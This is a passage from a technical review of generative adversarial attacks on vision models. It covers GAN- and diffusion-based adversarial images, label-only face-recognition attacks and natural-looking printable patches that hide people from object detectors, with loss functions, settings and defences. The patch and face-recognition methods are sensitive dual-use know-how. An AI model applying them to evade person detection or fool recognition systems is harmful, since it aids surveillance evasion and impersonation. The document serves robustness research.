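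That test used the noise-augmented attack with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, three times the distance the certificate covers. Without noise, accuracy fell only to 84.3 per cent, a loss of 13.9 points. Most of the headline loss therefore depends on noise that the certificate would not have covered even on a real digit. A fairer test of the generator's contribution would have added the same kind of noise to real digits.

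The pictures without noise lowered the accuracy of four other classifiers by 4.4 to 18.7 points. Adding noise made the attack much stronger against most of them, but slightly weaker against Raghunathan and colleagues' certified classifier. Misleading digits from a GAN seem to exploit weaknesses fairly specific to one network, at least when the attacker uses only that network to search for them.

### Retraining the generator: AT-GAN

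Searching for each picture is slow. Two methods from 2019 instead change the weights of the generator so that most of its outputs fool f. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, first train a class-conditional GAN in the normal way. They then copy its generator and train the copy, G′, to minimise

α · E[H(f(G′(z, y)), t)] + β · E[‖G(z, y) + ρ − G′(z, y)‖₂]

Here H is the cross-entropy, ρ is limited random noise, and α and β are weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label t. The second keeps each picture close to what the original generator G makes from the same code, so that it should still show class y.

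Wang and colleagues prove that the two generators' distributions converge as the distance between their pictures shrinks to zero, and therefore expect the attacks to be realistic and diverse. But in that limit, G′ would make the same pictures as G, and f presumably labels most of those correctly. A useful attack needs some distance between the generators' pictures, and the theorem doesn't guarantee realism when that distance is above zero.

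The table shows success rates in per cent against models trained on PGD examples:

| Target model | PGD | AC-GAN search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 5.9 | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| MNIST, model B | 36.2 | 80.7 | 95.6 |
| MNIST, model C | 9.6 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| MNIST, model D | 81.1 | 44.5 | 99.7 |
| CelebA, CNN | 11.4 | 89.8 | 99.6 |
| CelebA, VGG | 10.7 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 10.5 | 90.6 | 98.5 |

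On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, AT-GAN reached 91.6 to 93.5 per cent against the same kind of defence. It made 1,000 MNIST pictures in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for the AC-GAN search. If training the second generator took an hour, an attacker would have to make about 24,000 pictures before AT-GAN became faster overall than the AC-GAN search.

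Dunn and colleagues object that these success rates assume that every picture keeps its intended class. This is a serious weakness, because without a human check, a generator that ignores the class it receives could be counted as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues themselves mark some of AT-GAN's sample pictures as unrealistic.

AT-GAN also transfers less well to defended models than one would expect from its direct results. Against PGD-trained classifiers that it had not trained on, it succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time on MNIST, 15.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 17.6 per cent on CelebA. The AC-GAN search did better on all three, with 20.1, 30.3 and 38.8 per cent.

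### Dunn et al.: fine-tuning with the GAN's own loss

Dunn and colleagues keep the discriminator instead of a distance penalty, so their images can differ from the original generator's outputs by any amount, as long as they still look real. But looking real and fooling the classifier f tend to conflict. When the team trained a generator from scratch on both aims, the two gradients came to point in almost opposite directions.

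They dealt with this in three ways. They began with a fully trained GAN, where the conflict was much milder. They also multiplied the two losses instead of adding them, after passing each through the function

s(l) = 1 + exp(l) if l ≤ 0, and 2 + l otherwise

Suppose the fooling loss is the score of the true label minus the highest other score. If f scores the true label 3 above every other label, the factor is 5. If f scores a wrong label 3 above the true one, the factor is 1.05. It can never fall below 1, so making f more wrong barely reduces it further. Finally, a chosen share of training steps used only the ordinary GAN loss. Without those steps, nearly all the outputs soon fooled f, but they looked noticeably unrealistic.

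People confirmed the intended digit in 80 per cent of the pictures that fooled Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST classifier, in both targeted and untargeted attacks. For untargeted attacks on a classifier with no defence, the figure was 90 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the GAN fooled the certified classifier far less often, and when it did, people confirmed the digit in 66 per cent of untargeted cases and 58 per cent of targeted ones.

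The fine-tuned GAN's success rate of 80 per cent is somewhat below the 88.8 per cent from the AC-GAN search. The two methods' images were about equally realistic. Workers who were asked to find the generated digit in a pair were wrong 24 per cent of the time for the fine-tuned GAN and 21.8 per cent for the search.

Dunn and colleagues claim a speed-up of 400 to 2,000 times over the AC-GAN search, based on counting network passes rather than timing the attacks. Each search takes 100 to 500 steps, and each step runs both the generator and the classifier forwards and backwards, so a search takes 400 to 2,000 passes, while the fine-tuned generator needs one. The count excludes the fine-tuning and the extra pictures that an attacker must discard because they do not fool f. AT-GAN's measured speed-up of at least 750 times falls in the same range, so the claim is plausible for an attacker who needs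 many pictures.

The method also works on ImageNet in a limited sense. After 40 training steps, BigGAN, a large generator of photographs, fooled a classifier with more than 99 per cent of its outputs. Targeted attacks typically needed about 100 steps before the classifier labelled more than 10 per cent of outputs as the chosen class. The Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, fell from 70 to 12. Dunn and colleagues asked people to check only the MNIST pictures, so it is unclear how many of the ImageNet pictures still showed the intended object.

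### Latent-HSJA: searching StyleGAN2 with labels alone

All the attacks in this section so far use the gradients of f. Latent-HSJA, an attack on face-recognition models by Na and colleagues, needs only the labels that f outputs. It starts from the StyleGAN2 latent code of a photograph of person B and moves towards the code of a photograph of person A, so it generates new images but still needs source photographs.

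Its success rate is 100 per cent by construction, because it keeps only pictures that f labels "B". For a model that recognises 307 people, Na and colleagues report these scores for similarity to person A, where higher is better:

| Queries | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (pixels) | 0.538 | 0.569 | 0.663 | 0.728 | 0.821 | 0.895 |
| Latent-HSJA | 0.665 | 0.719 | 0.779 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.819 |

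Latent-HSJA does better than the pixel attack for the first 5,000 queries but then hardly improves, while the pixel attack keeps improving. As in Na and colleagues' test on gender, the comparison leaves out the reconstruction gap, which makes Latent-HSJA look better than it is. They suggest starting with the latent search and then switching to a pixel attack, but they did not test the combination.

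With Clarifai's permission, Na and colleagues also attacked its celebrity recognition service, which distinguishes more than 10,000 people. Five runs of about 20,000 queries each gave an average similarity of 0.694. At Clarifai's price, each picture cost about $20, which a determined attacker could easily afford. But five runs are very few, and no human judges confirmed whom the pictures resembled. The researchers admit that some results look wrong even when their codes are close to the source's.

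An attacker without a photograph of person B can sample faces from StyleGAN until the classifier f labels one as B. With a generator trained on other people's faces, 1,000 queries were enough to find a face for 183 of the 307 identities, and 80,000 were enough for 305. Such a face is only a starting point, because it may simply look like B, in which case the label is not much of an error.

### Training classifiers on generated adversaries

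Adding generated pictures to the training data with the right labels might correct the errors they reveal. Dunn and colleagues found that this quickly stopped the AC-GAN search from working, because its generator never changes and the classifier can learn the limited space that the attack explores. Their own attack recovered when they fine-tuned a GAN against the current classifier, which they did in each round before adding 80,000 of its pictures to the training data. After 30 rounds, a newly fine-tuned GAN still fooled the classifier with more than 80 per cent of its outputs. They do not report human labels for these rounds, so some of the later successes may be pictures that no longer show the intended digit.

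Results differ on how training with adversarial images affects accuracy on clean ones. Poursaeed and colleagues report that training on images from the AC-GAN search lowered clean accuracy from 99.5 to 98.2 per cent on MNIST, from 97.8 to 96.4 on SVHN and from 98.0 to 96.9 on CelebA. Accuracy on the adversarial images rose from between 12 and 17 per cent to about 85.

Their own method raised clean accuracy. It makes a picture with StyleGAN and then takes a few gradient steps in two sets of variables, one that controls style and one that controls fine detail. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, and left out any that needed more than ten steps to fool the model. These are the results in per cent:

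| Task | Clean, before | Clean, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN scenes | 88.9 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 95.7 | 96.2 | 0.0 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| Segmentation | 67.9 | 69.1 | 2.7 | 60.2 |
| Object detection (average precision) | 39.0 | 40.2 | 2.0 | 33.7 |

For segmentation and detection, they used a different generator, SPADE, which makes a picture from a map of labelled regions.

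Poursaeed and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, arguing that the AC-GAN attack degrades its pictures by requiring the target and auxiliary classifiers to disagree. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Song and colleagues gave the auxiliary term no weight on MNIST, and accuracy fell there too. Wrong labels seem a more likely cause. People rejected the intended class for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the AC-GAN pictures, so a classifier trained on them learns many false labels. For the StyleGAN pictures of LSUN classes, 99.2 per cent of majority votes matched the intended class.

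The gains from StyleGAN are small, and their cause is unclear because the retrained classifier was compared with the original, not with one trained on the same number of unaltered StyleGAN images. Extra data alone might explain an improvement of half a point. Poursaeed and colleagues note that in earlier StyleGAN work by Gowal and colleagues, adversarial training could do worse than random sampling. The safest reading is that training on well-labelled, realistic adversarial images need not reduce clean accuracy, whereas training on PGD examples reduced it from 88.9 to 81.2 per cent on LSUN.

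The StyleGAN method also gave the classifier some protection against attacks it was not trained on. The classifier averaged 42.1 per cent accuracy against PGD, small spatial distortions, recolouring and a perceptual attack. PAT, a defence trained on perceptual attacks, has a reported average of 36.5 per cent, but that figure includes the StyleGAN attack and leaves out the attack PAT was trained on. PAT averages 39.8 per cent on the same four attacks, so the difference in robustness is small. The StyleGAN-trained classifier had a larger advantage on clean images, with 89.5 per cent accuracy compared with 72.4 per cent for PAT.

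### What diffusion models change

Song and colleagues expected better generators to widen the realism gap between generated and perturbed images. The comparison by Maryam and colleagues supports this for complex photographs, where diffusion models produced more valid, label-preserving failures than simpler generators, but not for digits. The gain in valid labels matters more than a higher fooling rate would, because wrong or doubtful labels are the main weakness of the GAN attacks.

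Gradient searches through diffusion models take a lot of computation because they have to work back through all of the model's steps. The Latent Transfer Attack of 2026 avoids this by skipping the diffusion process, but it needs a source photograph and is still slow. Researchers also still use GANs to make test inputs. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) describes a system with two GANs that works on both latent codes and images to make the inputs more realistic.

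## Searching a fixed generator for an adversarial patch

An adversarial patch covers only one region of a scene, so an attacker can print it and put it in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). When they placed a sticker of their patch on a table beside a banana, the classifier VGG-16 changed its label from "banana" at 97 per cent confidence to "toaster" at 99 per cent.

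They look for the patch p that maximises

E[log P(t | A(p, x, l, r))]

Here t is the target label, and A pastes the patch into the image x at location l after a transformation r, such as a rotation. The average runs over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch has to work in scenes the attacker has never seen.

This objective does not constrain how the patch looks. Every pixel can take any value, and the search keeps the values that best fool the classifier, which usually produces saturated colours and strange patterns that people notice at once. Brown and colleagues believe that a classifier trained to give one label per photograph learns to label the most salient object, and that their patch is more salient to the network than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster worked far less well than the patch.

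A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of its effectiveness. But Brown and colleagues doubted that attackers always need a disguise, since many systems run without anyone checking the inputs, and people who see a patch may take it for art. Work on natural-looking patches assumes that someone is watching and would find an obvious patch suspicious.

### Hu and colleagues: a patch from BigGAN

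In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues try to hide people from detectors with a patch that looks like an ordinary picture. They keep a generator's weights fixed and search its latent space for the patch. In most tests the generator is BigGAN, which turns a class and a code of 120 numbers into a 128 × 128 pixel picture. They usually set the class to dog.

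The search starts from a random code z. At each step it generates the patch G(z), pastes it onto the clothing of the people in a batch of photographs, runs the detector and adjusts z by a gradient step to lower

L = L_det + 0.1 · L_tv

A detector such as YOLO outputs many boxes, each with a probability that the box contains an object and a probability that the object is a person. The detection term L_det takes the highest product of the two in each photograph and averages it over the batch. If one box has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 and another has 0.6 and 0.5, the products are 0.81 and 0.30, and only the 0.81 counts. The smoothness term L_tv, called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

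The attack is white-box because it backpropagates through the detector to update the latent code z. The search uses no discriminator, so the patch looks natural only if z stays among the codes from which the generator produces realistic images.

### The clipping threshold

BigGAN was trained on codes from a standard normal distribution and, like the generator in the inverter method, may produce nonsense from codes unlike those. Hu and colleagues therefore clip every number in the code z to between −τ and τ after each step. A higher τ allows a stronger attack but can make the patch less realistic.

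Their usual setting, τ = 50, is loose. It lets each number in the code range from −50 to 50, while only about 6 in 100,000 numbers from a standard normal distribution fall outside the range from −4 to 4. A random code of 120 numbers has a length of about 11, but a clipped code can be as long as 548. The clipping therefore rules out only extreme codes, and the realism of the patches probably depends more on where the search happens to end up.

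To test the trade-off, Hu and colleagues made five patches whose codes had different largest entries, and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. As the largest entry grew, the patches looked less natural and the attack became stronger. This trend is expected, but with one patch per setting, some of the differences could come from the random starting codes.

Hu and colleagues consider the trade-off between looking natural and fooling the detector inevitable. A detector trained on a large collection of photographs has already learned to ignore most natural variation, so a more natural patch is closer to what it ignores. This is a good argument that a natural look makes a patch less effective, but it doesn't establish by how much. The loss also depends on how many different pictures the generator can make.

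### The price of a natural look

The main test used 288 photographs from INRIA, a collection of pictures of people. The measure is average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds most of the people and raises few false alarms. Hu and colleagues treat each detector's output on the unaltered photographs as correct, so AP is 100 per cent without a patch. The pixel-by-pixel rival is a patch that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 and trained against a single detector, apparently YOLOv2. Lower figures mean a stronger attack:

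| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.03 | 73.75 | 78.91 | 76.71 | 75.74 | 73.00 |
| BigGAN, trained against the detector tested | 12.06 | 34.93 | 10.02 | 22.63 | 8.67 | 42.47 |
| BigGAN, trained against YOLOv2 | 12.06 | 43.50 | 32.12 | 50.56 | 24.89 | 52.54 |
| Pixel by pixel | 2.13 | 22.51 | 8.74 | 12.89 | 3.25 | 39.41 |

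A random patch lowers AP by about a quarter just by covering part of each person, so 75 per cent is a better baseline than 100. From that baseline, the pixel patch lowers YOLOv2's AP by 73 points and the BigGAN patch lowers it by 63, or 86 per cent as much. By this measure, making the patch look natural weakens the attack fairly little. However, the AP that remains with the BigGAN patch is nearly six times as high as with the pixel patch.

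The second row of the table understates how much effectiveness a patch loses by looking natural, because it uses a new BigGAN patch for each detector but the same pixel patch throughout. The third row is the fairer comparison. A BigGAN patch trained against the detector under test achieves 76 to 98 per cent of the pixel patch's improvement over a random patch. The BigGAN patch trained against YOLOv2 achieves 41 to 70 per cent on the five detectors it was not trained against. Making a patch look natural therefore weakens it much more when the attacker doesn't have the target detector.

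Training against several detectors at once did not solve this. A patch trained jointly against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny left YOLOv2 with an AP of 49.42 per cent, while a patch trained only against Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, lowered it to 28.26 per cent. Either the joint search settled on a poor solution, or BigGAN can generate few images of dogs that fool several detectors.

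The AP also depends on what the generated patch depicts. On YOLOv4-tiny, it was 25.16 per cent with a peacock patch and 8.67 per cent with the dog patch. Patches from a StyleGAN2 generator trained on anime faces left an AP of between 34 and 40 per cent.

### Surveys of naturalness

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys, in which they asked 24 people each to vote for the pictures that looked natural. In the first, the example from Thys and colleagues got 8.3 per cent of the possible votes, a patch by Wu and colleagues got 50.0 per cent, and two BigGAN patches got 66.7 and 75.0 per cent. In the second, a real photograph of a dog got 100 per cent and a BigGAN patch got 62.5 per cent.

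The gap between 8.3 and 66.7 per cent is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 50.0 and 66.7 per cent is only four people. The second survey suggests that more than a third of viewers could tell something was wrong with the generated dog. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of GANs at the time.

The participants judged the patches as separate pictures. Nobody asked them whether a patch would draw attention to a person wearing it, which the disguise is meant to prevent.

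### Rotation, size and printing

The AP figures come from patches that face the camera directly. When Hu and colleagues applied rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering together, AP on YOLOv4-tiny rose from 8.67 to 63.37 per cent, not far below the 75.74 for an unmodified random patch. Brown and colleagues had dealt with such changes by including them in training, but this hardly helped the BigGAN patch, for which AP was still 60.44 per cent. Of the transformations applied singly, training clearly helped only with rotation in the plane of the picture, where AP fell from 13.42 to 10.16 per cent.

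Hu and colleagues suspect that the latent space is too limited to contain a patch that works under every transformation. The result for joint training against several detectors is consistent with this, because there too the search has to meet several requirements at once by adjusting only 120 numbers.

Patch size also has a large effect. Halving the patch's scale relative to the person, from 0.2 to 0.1, raised AP from 17.27 to 74.60 per cent.

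In the physical test, one person wore a T-shirt with the printed patch and another wore an ordinary shirt, both about two metres from the camera. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt. It detected the person wearing the patch in 23.80 per cent of cases in a laboratory, 24.49 in a living room, 38.46 in a hallway, 44.33 on a balcony and 43.14 on grass. The paper gives 23.80 per cent as the indoor result, but the average of the three indoor settings is about 29. At this distance, the printed patch still worked against the detector it was trained on.

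### Searching without gradients

In *Patch of Invisibility*, Raz Lapid and two colleagues run a similar search without access to the detector's internals. The attacker sees only its boxes and confidence scores. They estimate the gradient with an evolution strategy, which tries n random variations of the current code and compares the results:

ĝ = (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ Lᵢ · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a list of normally distributed random numbers, Lᵢ is the loss of the patch made from z + σuᵢ, and σ sets how far the variations spread. The search then moves z a small step in the direction opposite to ĝ.

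Suppose the code z is a single number, σ is 0.1, and the search tries u = 1 and u = −1, with losses of 0.60 and 0.70. The estimate is (0.60 − 0.70) / (2 × 0.1) = −0.5, so the search increases z to reduce the loss. With 120 numbers, a full estimate would take two trials per number, or 240 trials. Lapid and colleagues used between 50 and 110, which takes less computation but gives a noisier direction.

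Each search was limited to 110,000 queries, with each candidate patch counted as one query. But the loss in the paper is averaged over a set of photographs, so an attacker might have to send the detector many times that number of pictures.

The loss has the same detection and smoothness terms as the one by Hu and colleagues, except that the detection term adds up the scores of all the boxes that contain a person instead of taking the highest. Lapid and colleagues found that the patches often turned abstract, so they added a third term that uses a classifier to penalise a patch for not resembling its intended class. They also clip the code at τ = 10, which is tighter than 50 but still far outside the usual range.

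The paper gives inconsistent sizes for its latent codes and patches. Its method section describes codes of 128 numbers and patches of 256 × 256 pixels, and claims that searching codes instead of pixels cuts the number of dimensions by a factor of 1,000. Its experiments use codes of 120 numbers and patches of 128 × 128 pixels. With three colours per pixel, each of these patches has 49,152 values, about 410 times as many as its code.

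These are the AP figures on the INRIA photographs, in per cent. The evolution strategy ran with eight settings, and the table gives the best and worst of them:

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Evolution over codes, best | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 57.3 |
| Evolution over codes, worst | 33.4 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 77.7 |
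| Random search over codes | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 87.0 |
| Evolution over pixels | 77.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 | 87.7 |
| Sparse-RS, over pixels | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 | 82.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, with gradients | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| Thys and colleagues, with gradients | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 85.9 |

Even the worst setting beat every competing black-box method on every detector. On Tiny-YOLOv3, evolution over latent codes left an AP of 23.2 per cent, compared with 77.7 for evolution over pixels and 68.2 for random search over codes. The evolution strategy needs the small latent space because about a hundred trials give very little information about which way to move tens of thousands of pixel values.

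The pixel-based attacks may not have found their best patches. A Sparse-RS patch made against YOLOv5s lowered Tiny-YOLOv3's AP to 33.9 per cent, while the Sparse-RS patch made against Tiny-YOLOv3 itself lowered it only to 41.6. The same happened with Square Attack, another pixel method. Both searches against Tiny-YOLOv3 therefore missed a stronger patch, so the true gap is probably smaller than the table shows.

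Lapid and colleagues also say that their attack beat the white-box methods on YOLOv5s and SSD-L, but it beat only one of the two methods on each detector.

The transformer detector, L-DETR, kept the highest AP under every attack. Patches made against the other four detectors left it with an AP of 77 to 80 per cent. The best patch made against L-DETR lowered its AP by 38 points, slightly more than the 35-point drop on SSD-L, which had a much lower starting AP. Oddly, the two white-box attacks did worse than the attack without access to gradients. Lapid and colleagues ran both white-box attacks with their default settings, which may suit YOLO better than transformers, so some of L-DETR's apparent robustness could come from poor tuning.

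Forty people rated the naturalness of three patches from each method on a scale from 1 to 7. After the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the evolution strategy's patches averaged 72.3, those by Hu and colleagues 59.6 and those by Thys and colleagues 14.6. Exactly one of the nine patches scored 0 and one scored 100, so the conversion probably set the lowest-rated patch to 0 and the highest to 100. If so, the scores only show how the nine patches compare with each other. The patch that scored 100 was by Hu and colleagues, whose other two scored 54 and 25. With so much variation and so few patches, the higher average is weak evidence that the evolution strategy makes more natural patches than Hu and colleagues' method.

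The experiments were all digital, and Lapid and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Flower patches and the 2022 feasibility study

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) look for natural-looking patches that fool image classifiers. They use a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, trained on photographs of flowers, and search for a generated flower that causes errors in any picture where it appears. On their project page, they show a flower that makes a face-recognition model give a wrong identity chosen by the attacker.

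According to *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, the flower patches succeeded up to three times as often as LaVAN, an earlier patch attack that did not aim for a natural look. Against person detectors, by contrast, the pixel patch beat BigGAN's dog patches every time. Whether a natural-looking patch beats a conspicuous one evidently depends on which conspicuous patch it is compared with.

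The feasibility study, by Svetlana Pavlitskaya and two colleagues, tried a harder task. Their patch stays at a fixed place in the picture and has to hide the objects around it as well as those it covers. Patches trained against a detector turned out to have a much wider effect than Brown and colleagues had expected. They had thought a detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and treat the rest of the scene normally, but one patch made with BigGAN hid cars and a cyclist that it did not touch.

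Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared a frozen generator with one that trains at the same time as the patch. Training both together at first produced distorted patches that did not affect nearby objects. Extra updates to the generator gave recognisable flowers, but the attack was weaker than with an ordinary patch. Patches from the frozen generators grew darker with training, and BigGAN's daisy became a black square. Randomly changing brightness and contrast during training restored the flower.

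For their final test, they trained patches on 1,101 photographs of people, cars and bicycles, except for the patch made with the method of Hu and colleagues, which trained on the INRIA photographs. They tested the patches on 45 other pictures. These are the AP figures for YOLOv3, in per cent:

| Patch | All classes | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 80.3 |
| Plain black square | 4.2 | 55.2 |
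| Pixel by pixel | 3.4 | 28.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, daisy | 3.8 | 40.4 |
| Frozen BigGAN, two patches | 4.4 and 4.1 | 39.3 and 32.0 |
| Frozen smaller GAN | 3.8 | 41.2 |
| Generator trained with the patch | 3.9 | 46.0 |

The figures for all classes are nearly useless for comparing the patches, because a black square did about as well as any of them. The figures for people are more informative. The pixel patch leads again, with the best BigGAN patch within 4 points of it. The paper reports that the patch by Hu and colleagues had the best result for people, but its table contradicts this. The test used only 45 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little.

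### How much depends on the starting code

The two BigGAN patches in that table came from the same method but differ by 7 points. A gradient search moves downhill from its starting point, so different random starting codes can lead to different patches. *AdvART* (Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues, 2023) shows several attempts with the method of Hu and colleagues, using both BigGAN and StyleGAN, in which the final patch was not realistic at all.

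Hu and colleagues also trained one patch on the INRIA photographs and another on MPII, a set of pictures of people in motion, from different starting codes. When tested on MPII, the INRIA patch lowered YOLOv4-tiny's AP to 0.51 per cent, while the MPII patch lowered it only to 7.92 per cent. Training on a different set of photographs from the test set should not make a patch more effective, so the starting code is a likely reason for the difference.

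Published results may therefore come from good runs. Hu and colleagues report an AP of 8.67 per cent on YOLOv4-tiny, while Lapid and colleagues measured 14.5 per cent for the same method. The setups differ in some details, but an attacker who runs the search once should probably expect a result closer to 14.5 per cent.

Guesmi and colleagues adjust the patch's pixels directly instead of using a generator, and add a loss term that keeps the patch similar to a chosen work of art. They report an AP of 8.81 per cent on YOLOv4-tiny, even though they trained the patch with transformations that weaken the BigGAN patch. Twenty people gave their patch an average naturalness score of 94.45 per cent, compared with 47.75 per cent for a patch by Hu and colleagues.

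These results need independent confirmation. Guesmi and colleagues report four AP figures for their YOLOv3-tiny patch (34.93, 37.46, 41.46 and 56.29) that are identical to those Hu and colleagues had already published for a YOLOv3 patch, which looks like a copying error. When another group later compared patches, the art patch succeeded against YOLOv4-tiny 33.9 per cent of the time, barely more than a plain grey patch at 30.0 per cent.

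### Diffusion models as the generator

That comparison comes from *DiffPatch* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose April 2025 version replaces the GAN with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. The attack starts from a picture the user chooses, such as a cartoon cat, instead of a random code. It finds the noisy code that the model would have halfway through generating this picture, changes that code within a set limit and runs the remaining 25 of 50 steps. Starting halfway leaves less room for small changes to grow into large ones, so the patch still resembles the original picture.

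Hu and colleagues calculate the detection loss from only the most confident box in each photograph, while DiffPatch averages it over all the boxes that overlap with a real person. With averaging, training was steadier and the patch became effective sooner.

Wang and colleagues tested patches trained against YOLOv4-tiny on eleven detectors, including YOLOv4-tiny itself. These are the success rates on the INRIA photographs, in per cent, with averages calculated from their results:

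| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny | Average of 11 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 30.0 | 18.8 |
| DiffPatch's source picture, unaltered | 36.9 | 26.7 |
| *AdvART* | 33.9 | 21.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, GAN | 78.9 | 40.2 |
| DiffPatch | 79.1 | 41.8 |
| T-SEA, pixel by pixel | 56.8 | 45.3 |

The diffusion patch and the GAN patch are about equally strong, with the GAN patch doing better on six of the eleven detectors. T-SEA, a pixel-based attack designed to transfer, was weaker on YOLOv4-tiny but had the highest average. This again suggests that looking natural weakens a patch more on detectors the attacker has not trained against.

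DiffPatch beats the GAN by 0.2 points on YOLOv4-tiny only when the whole procedure is run twice. After one run, its success rate was 75.5 per cent, below the GAN's. The second run raised it to 79.1 per cent but lowered the naturalness score from 77.6 to 69.4. A model computes that score by comparing the patch with a written description of the source picture, so the score measures whether the patch still shows the same thing, not whether people would find it natural.

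The results on transformer detectors are mixed. A patch trained against DETR succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.4 per cent for a grey patch. Against the newer RT-DETR, the trained patch succeeded 56.3 per cent of the time and the grey patch 16.5 per cent. Transformers are therefore not always as hard to attack as Lapid and colleagues found L-DETR to be.

*Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier diffusion attack, which uses a model trained on photographs of cats. Instead of clipping the code, the attack uses a loss term that keeps the code's mean and variance close to those of a standard normal distribution. This seems a better constraint than a threshold of 50, because a code full of extreme values would have far too large a variance. Compared with the published figures for the GAN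 patch, the attack was slightly stronger on YOLOv2, with an AP of 11.73 per cent, and weaker on YOLOv4-tiny, with 15.48 per cent. For YOLOv4 the paper gives both 19.34 and 26.34 per cent. The GAN patch's figure is 22.63, so the attack is stronger by the first figure and weaker by the second.

Chen and colleagues surveyed two groups of 30 people and reported a naturalness score of 87.3 per cent. They also found that the detector recognised the patch as a cat, while it had not recognised the GAN's dogs as dogs. These results are modest evidence that diffusion models make more convincing pictures, though the attacks are no stronger.

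*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several more latent-diffusion attacks on detectors, and notes that DiffPatch is named BadPatch in its latest revision. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) uses both a GAN and a frozen diffusion model against face recognition, because its unconstrained patch had a harsh texture that was hard to print. Making a patch look natural is still difficult without a generator. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) adds a loss term to help blend its patch into clothing, but acknowledges that the result could look more natural.

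### What patch defences achieve

Adversarial training against small pixel changes does not guarantee protection against patches. Many defences therefore try to find and remove the patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists examples, including one that locates patches with a diffusion model and another that cuts them out and fills in the gap.

A patch that looks like a dog might be harder to find than a garish one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images in total. They conclude that natural patches are hard to defend against because of their data distribution and not their frequencies, although the usual explanation is that these patches lack the fine, noisy detail that defences look for in ordinary ones. Presumably, a defence that has learned what patches look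 like from noisy examples does not recognise a dog as a patch. If so, adding natural patches to the training data could improve defences.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a defence's accuracy at finding patches is a poor measure of how well it protects the detector. A defence can outline a patch correctly, and the detector can still miss the person behind it. The AP for the attacked objects is a much better measure.

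*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a defence that combines frequency analysis of the image with adversarial training. Faster R-CNN with this defence kept an AP of at least 89.62 per cent against a range of natural patches. The BigGAN patches by Hu and colleagues left an undefended Faster R-CNN with 42 to 62 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the tests were different.

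The natural patches in the 2026 test were ready-made, so they had probably not been trained against the defended detector. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who do adapt to a defence can get past most of it, though defences that use complex or random processing, or properties that all patches share, held up relatively well. An adaptive attacker who also wants a natural patch has fewer options, because the patch must fool the detector, get past the defence and be something the generator can produce. The GAN patches were already poor at fooling several detectors at once, so a defence might weaken them more than it weakens pixel patches.

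## How whole-image, inverter and patch methods differ

AdvGAN, the inverter method and patch search all use a generator, but they change different parts of a picture. A 128 × 128 pixel colour photograph of a person standing in front of a church has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values, each between 0 and 255. A classifier labels the photograph "church", and an object detector finds the person.

### One photograph, three attacks

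A perturbation generator such as AdvGAN takes the photograph and outputs 49,152 small numbers, one to add to each of the photograph's values. If no value may change by more than 8, a value of 120 in the sky ends up between 112 and 128. Every value can change, but the photograph still shows the same person and church.

The inverter method first reduces the photograph to a code of perhaps 128 numbers. The search changes this code, and the generator draws a whole new picture from it. Each number in the code must represent 384 pixel values on average, so most of the fine detail disappears. The new church may have a sharper roof and a different sky, and if the generator learned only from pictures of empty churches, the person will probably vanish.

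In patch search, the generator draws a dog from a code of 120 numbers. The attacker shrinks the dog to 32 × 32 pixels and pastes it onto the person's shirt. This overwrites 3,072 of the image's values and leaves the other 46,080 unchanged.

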